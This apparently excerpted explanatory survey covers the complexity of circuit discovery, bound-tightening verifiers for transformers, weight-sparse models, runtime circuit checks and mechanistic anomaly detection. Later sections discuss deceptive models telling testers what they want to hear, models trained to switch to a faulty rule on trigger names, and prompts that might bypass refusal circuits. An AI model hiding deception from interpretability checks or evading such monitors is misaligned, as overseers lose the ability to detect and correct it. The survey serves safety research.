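In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how quickly the time needed to answer questions about circuits grows with network size. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a component. Most questions have a local version, about known inputs, and a global version, about every possible input.

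Computer scientists sort such problems into classes:

- **Polynomial time:** an algorithm can solve the problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size.
- **NP:** an algorithm can quickly check a proposed solution, but finding one may take far longer.
- **coNP:** an algorithm can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but showing that there are none may take far longer.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** even checking a proposed solution may require a long search.

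A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Almost all computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem in polynomial time.

| Question | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most u neurons match the network? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
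| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output stay the same whichever neurons (up to k) one removes from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit matches the network and contains a neuron known to be essential to it? | polynomial time | unknown |

The first row shows why guaranteeing a match on every input is harder than checking for a match on one. We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running both the circuit and the network and comparing their outputs, but to check it on every input, we have to search for an input on which they differ.

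Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit is hard by turning a known hard problem into it. Suppose we want to know whether a group contains four people who are all friends with one another. We build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each friendship. A friendship neuron is active only if the neurons for both friends are, and the output is 1 only if at least six friendship neurons are active. Four people form six pairs, so a circuit of 12 neurons (four people, six friendships, an input and an output) can output 1 only if all four people are friends with one another. An algorithm that quickly found small circuits in every network could find such sets of friends of any size, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

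The question in the third row, which Adolfi and colleagues call circuit robustness, comes closest to the no-influence claim. If the chosen group is a circuit's complement and k is its size, a "yes" means that any part of the complement can be removed without changing the output. The no-influence claim is instead about patching the whole complement at once with values from other inputs. A single counterexample would disprove either claim, so a proof has to rule out every possible one. Most computer scientists believe that some true claims of this kind have no short proof.

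Checking robustness is manageable if the chosen group is small. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and we can try them all on one input, however large the rest of the network is. But the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small have about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets, which is too many to try. For the global version, the known method also requires few input neurons.

The problem in the last row is easy because a binary search solves it. We order the neurons and remove them from the start of the list. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed. We try removing half, then keep halving the stretch between a point where the output is right and a later point where it is wrong. When the two points are one neuron apart, that neuron is essential to the remaining circuit. This takes about ten runs for 1,000 neurons. But the circuit may still contain many unnecessary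 neurons, and we know only that it works on the input we used. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which also runs in polynomial time, is suited to finding circuits like this one and unlikely to solve the harder problems.

Approximation doesn't generally help either. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a matching circuit that has at most a fixed number more neurons than the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally.

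These worst-case results show that no algorithm is fast on every network, including networks built to encode hard puzzles, but a network trained on text might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Hard problems are often solvable in practice, and the verifier used by Hadad and colleagues handled an NP-hard problem on small vision networks. Someone who already has a circuit can check it without searching for the smallest one, but they still have to search over inputs.

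The hardness results also cover only circuits that reproduce the network's output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave it to future work whether allowing some error would make the questions easier. A certificate with a tolerance of δ allows such error, so their results don't settle how hard that certificate is to obtain.

### Why do bounds get looser with depth?

Exact verification is usually too slow for large networks, so verifiers calculate a range guaranteed to contain each layer's outputs and use it to calculate the next layer's range. As in the earlier ReLU example, a range that is too wide can make a proof fail even when the network is safe.

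We can see how the ranges widen in an invented network that carries two numbers, p and q, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, s = p + q and d = p − q. The second recovers the original numbers, since p = (s + d) ÷ 2 and q = (s − d) ÷ 2. The simplest verifier records that s and d each lie between −2 and 2 but forgets how they are related. It therefore allows s and d to be 2 at the same time, and concludes that p could be 2. Repeating the two layers doubles the range each time:

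| Layers | True range of p | Verifier's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 |
| 12 | −1 to 1 | −64 to 64 |

Better verifiers record how each value depends on the input and would get this example exactly right. But they have to approximate nonlinear steps, and later layers can magnify the errors.

The same thing can happen across the components outside a circuit. Suppose GPT-2 small favours "Mary" by 3.56 on some sentence, and a verifier proves that patching can change each of the 118 omitted heads' contributions by at most 0.05. Together, these bounds allow a change of 118 × 0.05 = 5.9, which is enough to reverse the answer. But suppose the heads form 59 pairs, and in each pair one head's change always cancels the other's to within 0.001. The total change is then at most 0.059. The verifier can't prove this from the separate bounds,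 even though each of them is correct. To prove from separate bounds alone that the answer can't flip, it would have to show that no head's contribution can change by more than about 0.03.

### What do attention and words add?

A head's attention score is a sum of products of the entries of two vectors, a query and a key. Both vectors depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two varying numbers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from two flat surfaces that always lie on or above the product. If q and k are both between −1 and 1, the surfaces are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1:

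| q | k | True product | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither bound is always better. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result would no longer be flat, and carrying such bounds through many layers takes exponentially more time. Liu and colleagues express the smaller bound using a ReLU, since the smaller of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). Verifiers can already approximate ReLUs well. On most of 1,400 verification tasks across ten sentiment classifiers, this gave more precise results than the previous best method.

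These errors add up because each attention score in GPT-2 small is the sum of 64 products, divided by 8. If the bound on each product is too high by 1, as in the last row, the bound on the score is too high by 8. Softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, exponentiates them, so a score that is too high by 8 makes its token's weight relative to the others nearly 3,000 times too large.

Ataei (2026) argues in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that softmax is not the main problem. Ataei proves that finding a single attention head's worst case is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if the query can vary and each token's vector can move within a box. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed quickly.

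Ataei also developed a verifier for single heads that jointly considers where a head attends and what it copies. Halving the allowed change in the input roughly halves how far the head's output can move, but it cuts the bound's error to about a quarter, so the bound is nearly exact for small changes. On every head of GPT-2 small, the bound was tighter than those from two standard methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei traces part of the standard methods' looseness to the problem in the example with 118 heads. They add up the worst case of each operation instead of finding the worst case of all the operations together.

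Another difficulty is that words don't vary continuously. A verifier for images can cover every small change in brightness, but no word lies halfway between "drink" and "snack". One option, used by Liu and colleagues, is to let each word's vector move up to a small distance ε in any direction. A proof for this region covers any synonym whose vector falls inside it. But the region also contains vectors that don't belong to any word, so the verifier may fail to prove a claim that is true of all real sentences.

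The other option is to list the allowed replacements. With 20 choices at each of 14 positions, there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ possible sentences. Ataei shows that the exact worst case over such a list can be computed quickly for a single head, but a proof about the whole model would also have to account for how the replacements affect every later layer.

### Proofs based on understanding the network

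If we know how a network works, we may be able to prove something about its behavior on all inputs without checking each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

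The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so it attends mostly to the largest and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to shorten their proofs. They assumed that any part of the model the explanation didn't cover would take whatever values did the most harm, a method they call pessimal ablation.

They wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

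| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse where the head attends, what it copies and the path around it separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the path around the head by simple patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |

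The strategy in the second row relies on a theorem about this type of transformer. The theorem implies, for example, that the model is right on the input 10, 50, 30, 20 if it is right on every input that has 50 as its largest number, ends in 20, and is made from 50, 20 and 10 or from 50, 20 and 30. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Reusing intermediate results avoids much of the remaining work.

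For the same model, shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. The proof that guarantees 61.0% accuracy allows for errors on more than a third of inputs, though the model makes almost none. Even among proofs of equal length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely.

One part the explanation leaves out is how a number's position affects the attention it gets. Ablating this part (setting it to zero) changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, which suggests that it doesn't matter. But a proof has to allow for the worst combination of position effects.

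Knowing which parts cancel can make a bound much tighter. Suppose we want a lower bound on f + g, where f = k + a and g = −k + b, with k between −5 and 5 and a and b between −0.1 and 0.1. If we bound f and g separately, each could be as low as −5.1, so we can only guarantee that the sum is at least −10.2. If we first move k from f to g, it cancels, and the sum is at least −0.2. Gross and colleagues use a version of this trick that moves an average from one term to the other. Without it, their guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

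This only works when the cancellation has a pattern we can describe. The attention scores in these models come from a product of several matrices, and that product is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the product by this pattern causes only a small error. To save time, however, Gross and colleagues approximated the individual matrices first, and they then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

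They call these compounding structureless errors. The errors don't build up in the real model, but the researchers could show this only by multiplying out the matrices, which is the work they wanted to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, this is a serious problem for certifying circuits, because the complement consists mostly of unexplained components.

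Gross and other collaborators later extended the approach to small networks trained on modular addition and on group operations, which are also toy tasks.

### How large a transformer have researchers certified?

The answer depends on what the certificate has to cover:

| Source | Network | Inputs covered | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | one layer, about 8,300 parameters | all 16.8 million | average accuracy of at least 95.3% |
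| Liu and colleagues | sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT | one sentence at a time, with small changes to chosen words' vectors | the classification stays the same |
| Ataei | single heads of GPT-2 small | small changes to the vectors that the head reads | a limit on the head's output |
| Somani | a modified network the size of GPT-2 small | 1,280 listed prompts | a three-edge circuit chooses the right quotation mark |

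Of these networks, Somani's is the largest with a proof that covers a whole circuit, but none of the four proofs shows that the components outside a circuit have no influence.

### Could better methods close the gap?

Liu and colleagues' and Ataei's results show that bounds are improving. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that solvers and related methods still work only on small networks, but predicts that progress will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Ataei's tighter bounds apply to one head at a time, and adding up the bounds for 118 heads could still fail to account for cancellation between the heads.

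Researchers could also look for better ways to describe what a network computes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes matching types of transformer with simpler, well-understood models of computation, so that existing theorems show what each type can and can't do. Because such theorems apply to every model with the same architecture, they can't show on their own that training left particular heads idle in one model. Gross and colleagues' results suggest that understanding the trained weights can make proofs much shorter, but someone has to understand them first, and the models explained in their study have a single head.

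A third possibility, which Gross and colleagues suggest, is to guarantee what typically happens rather than the worst case, assuming that unexplained errors are unrelated. If each of the 118 heads changes the logit difference by 0.05 in a random direction, the total change is typically about 0.5, far less than the margin of 3.56. Like the sampling bounds on percentiles, such a guarantee would allow exceptions. It would also fail if the heads changed the logit difference in the same direction, and someone trying to defeat the circuit would look for an input that makes them do so.

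## What can be done where no certificate is available?

A developer who can't prove that the components outside a circuit have no influence can instead remove those components, train or build a model with fewer connections, or check each answer as the model produces it.

### Running only the circuit

The simplest option is to deploy the circuit with its complement frozen at values a₀. The system then computes C(x; a₀), and no input can change the complement's values. This requires no proof, and the circuit usually takes less compute to run than the full model.

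A circuit run on its own is a different system from the full model, so tests of the full model no longer apply to it. For example, the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small gives the right name on most of the sentences that the full model gets wrong. But researchers have shown only that this circuit can complete one kind of sentence, so anyone using it in place of the model would have to make sure it never receives any other kind.

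Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked how anyone could prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, and whether understanding 99% of the model, or 99.99%, would be enough. In the discussion of Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), one reader suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they cover. A third worried that the 99.9% would include a long list of rules that make sense individually but might combine in unexpected ways.

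In the closest test on a larger model, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model often changed its top prediction when it ran on features alone, without the error nodes.

### Training a model with few connections

Developers can also train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

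The researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did well enough with everything else frozen at its average. The circuits were made up of single neurons and single channels of the attention heads and residual stream, and each nonzero weight counted as an edge. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

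The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits still did the tasks with everything else mean-ablated, and that the models did much worse when only the circuits were ablated. These checks correspond to the cases of the completeness criterion where K is empty and where K is the whole circuit.

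Understanding a circuit can also reveal its flaws. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal, and the full model did close nested lists incorrectly when given one. The circuit would presumably make the same mistake if run alone, because the averaging happens within it.

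Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

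Researchers have tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. Bridges can therefore help researchers find something in the dense model that affects its answer, but they leave all its connections in place.

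### Do absent weights give a missing-path argument?

A zero weight means that the connection is absent from the model, whereas an edge that a search such as ACDC leaves out of its diagram is still there. Leo Gao, in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, considers this the big advantage of weight sparsity, because researchers can be sure that the interactions are sparse. But to prove that the components outside a circuit have no influence, researchers would need to show that no path leads from those components to the output.

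The published circuits are not isolated in this way. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels of the nested-list circuit have 283 such edges.

Indirect paths also multiply quickly. Gao and colleagues left each neuron at least four nonzero weights. If a neuron writes to four channels, and each channel feeds four neurons in the next layer, it can affect up to 16 neurons in that layer, 256 in the second and 4,096 in the third.

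A component with no path of nonzero weights to the output can still affect it by changing the scale factor used in normalisation. Zero weights can prove that two components have no direct connection, which should leave a verifier with fewer connections to bound, but they don't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires that researchers can replace any supposedly irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on the training data without hurting performance. This is close to testing the no-influence claim on samples, and in early experiments it was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still reasonable evidence, because if a circuit did depend on the frozen nodes, giving them unnatural values should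 usually make it perform worse.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that circuits found in sparse models are faithful. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, creating the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove. The task was to follow a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he".

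Drori also searched for circuits that complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". In every sentence used for the search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually match the first person. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. Anyone who deployed such a circuit alone would lose the full model's ability to complete these sentences correctly.

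Drori attributes the problem to the search method rather than to sparse training. The search used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but these may be less faithful. Normalisation explains part of the problem, because it magnifies the small contributions that remain in the circuit. When Drori held the normalisation scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well.

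One reader proposed a tougher search, in which an adversary chooses which omitted nodes to ablate and tries to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. A circuit could then no longer perform well only because a convenient combination of nodes was removed. The search tests many combinations, but failing to break the circuit would still not prove that the omitted nodes never matter.

Later work suggests that much of a sparse model remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each sampled weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. They found reliable short descriptions for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helped, but most nonzero weights still had no reliable description.

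In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In each layer of their five-layer model, only eight of 8,192 neurons are active on any token. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. With those 11 set to zero, the rest of the model still gave "eat" about a fifth of its original probability. The other neurons could therefore do some of the task without those 11, even in a model designed to be easy to interpret.

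### Building the missing paths into the model

A model can satisfy the no-influence claim exactly if its designers decide where information can flow before they train it. Tull and colleagues describe text circuits built this way, in which each person or thing has its own wire and the words that relate them are boxes joining the wires. If no path leads from Claire's wire to Bob's, Claire's cannot influence Bob's, even when the boxes are neural networks.

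This guarantee is stronger than any provided by a sparse model's scattered zeros, because the missing paths correspond to a statement people can understand. It also holds whatever values the weights take, so developers don't have to prove it again after further training.

The drawback is that the model can't use information that its wiring excludes. Someone who reads that Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire might guess something about Bob from the conversation with Claire, but this model can't. The wiring also depends on the text, so a mistake in working out the grammar could connect the wrong people. The guarantee covers only what happens after that step, and it doesn't explain what happens inside a box that contains a neural network.

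The text circuit in this argument covers one sentence about three people. Tull and colleagues offer a theoretical framework but don't demonstrate it at the scale of a language model, and they leave open how a model could learn such structure from data.

### Comparing the circuit and the model on every input

Developers can also keep the full model and run the circuit beside it as a check. For each input x, the system calculates

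|M(x) − C(x; a₀)|

and accepts the model's answer only if the difference is at most δ. Otherwise it sends the input to a person or refuses to answer. This guarantees that every accepted answer is close to the circuit's, even on inputs that nobody anticipated. It avoids the need to prove anything about all inputs by checking only those that actually arrive. It costs up to one extra run per input, plus the work of dealing with whatever the check rejects.

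The circuit doesn't need to be a perfect copy of the model to be useful here. The 26-head circuit agrees with nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its errors. If the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured hold across all 100,000 of their sentences, comparing the two preferred names would give roughly these results:

| Model's answer | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| right | 98,620 | 500 |
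| wrong | 130 | 750 |

About 60% of the flagged answers would be errors, and the check would catch 85% of all errors. The extended circuit would describe the model better but would be a much worse check, because it would reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

However, this check works only for behaviours that have a circuit. A wrong answer can also pass if the circuit and the model are both wrong, as they probably would be on the very long lists.

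### When the answers agree but the reasons differ

The circuit and the full model can give the same answer even if the circuit didn't produce it in the full model. In the two-path network, for example, Q could supply the answer after P has failed. A model might also give the right answer by using a bad rule that happens to work on this input but would fail on another.

Researchers can use mechanistic anomaly detection to look for such cases in the model's internal activity. They record this activity on inputs they trust, then flag new inputs that produce unusual activity. They don't need to understand the activity or know in advance what might go wrong.

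Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The main detectors learned only from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to distinguish the two kinds of prompt on harder questions with names they hadn't seen.

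One detector measures how far the activations a are from their trusted average μ:

distance² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where Σ describes how the trusted activations vary together. With a single activation, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. A value 3 above the average is therefore suspicious if the standard deviation is 1, but not if it is 10.

Another version applies the same formula to estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the answer. This is closer to circuit analysis because it looks for inputs on which an unusual set of heads matters.

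The table gives each detector's average AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen faulty-rule prompt as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Model | Detector uses | All questions | Faulty rule gives the right answer | Faulty rule gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | activations | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
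| Mistral 7B | effects of heads | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | activations | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | effects of heads | 0.639 | 0.682 | 0.609 |

The fourth column matters most because comparing answers can't reveal that the model used the faulty rule on questions where that rule gives the right answer. These detectors did at least as well on those questions as on the rest.

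But some of this success may come from recognising names rather than detecting different reasoning. The original test used only "Alice" and "Bob", and adding more names made detection harder on most of the question sets. The remaining success could still depend partly on the kind of name in the prompt.

The results also varied between tasks. Some detectors were perfect on addition, but the average detector did no better than chance when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. No detector worked on every task and model. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful when little is at stake, but needs to improve before anyone relies on it for more serious risks.

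When anomalies are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 80% of anomalies but also flags 20% of normal inputs, and one input in 1,000 is anomalous. Among a million inputs, it would flag 800 anomalies and 199,800 normal inputs, so only about one alarm in 250 would be real.

### What circuits can contribute to a safety argument

Some developers hope that interpretability will eventually provide strong guarantees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of finding them one by one.

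Nanda responded that he no longer believed interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. A deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, while faking its internal activity seems much harder. But current interpretability tools make errors, and failing to find a deceptive circuit doesn't show that there isn't one. He thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will be highly reliable for AI systems far more capable than people, unless there is a major breakthrough. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

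Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, because it may catch problems that other methods miss. If two methods each miss one dangerous model in ten and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 100. If they miss the same models, the second method adds nothing. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that his team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods it could test on concrete safety problems.

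*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a verifier to show that an AI system meets a safety specification, according to a mathematical model of the world. The proposal includes checks made while the system runs as well as proofs completed beforehand. A proof about what a system does wouldn't need to identify which components do it, so this approach could succeed without a certified circuit. But if the proof had to cover the network itself, it would still be difficult for large networks.

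Gao and colleagues at OpenAI take a position between these. They suggest training a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal, and using it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They also say that safety guarantees based on interpretability require a way to check that the explanation is faithful, and that their own circuits don't fully pass such a check.

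More recent statements are also cautious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 treats attribution graphs as an aid to investigation. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they are based on incomplete understanding.

In a safety case about refusals, for example, a circuit could support the claim that certain features help cause a model to refuse dangerous requests. Testers could then look for prompts that suppress those features, and developers could monitor the features during use. But the developers would need other evidence that no prompt can bypass the refusals through the rest of the model.
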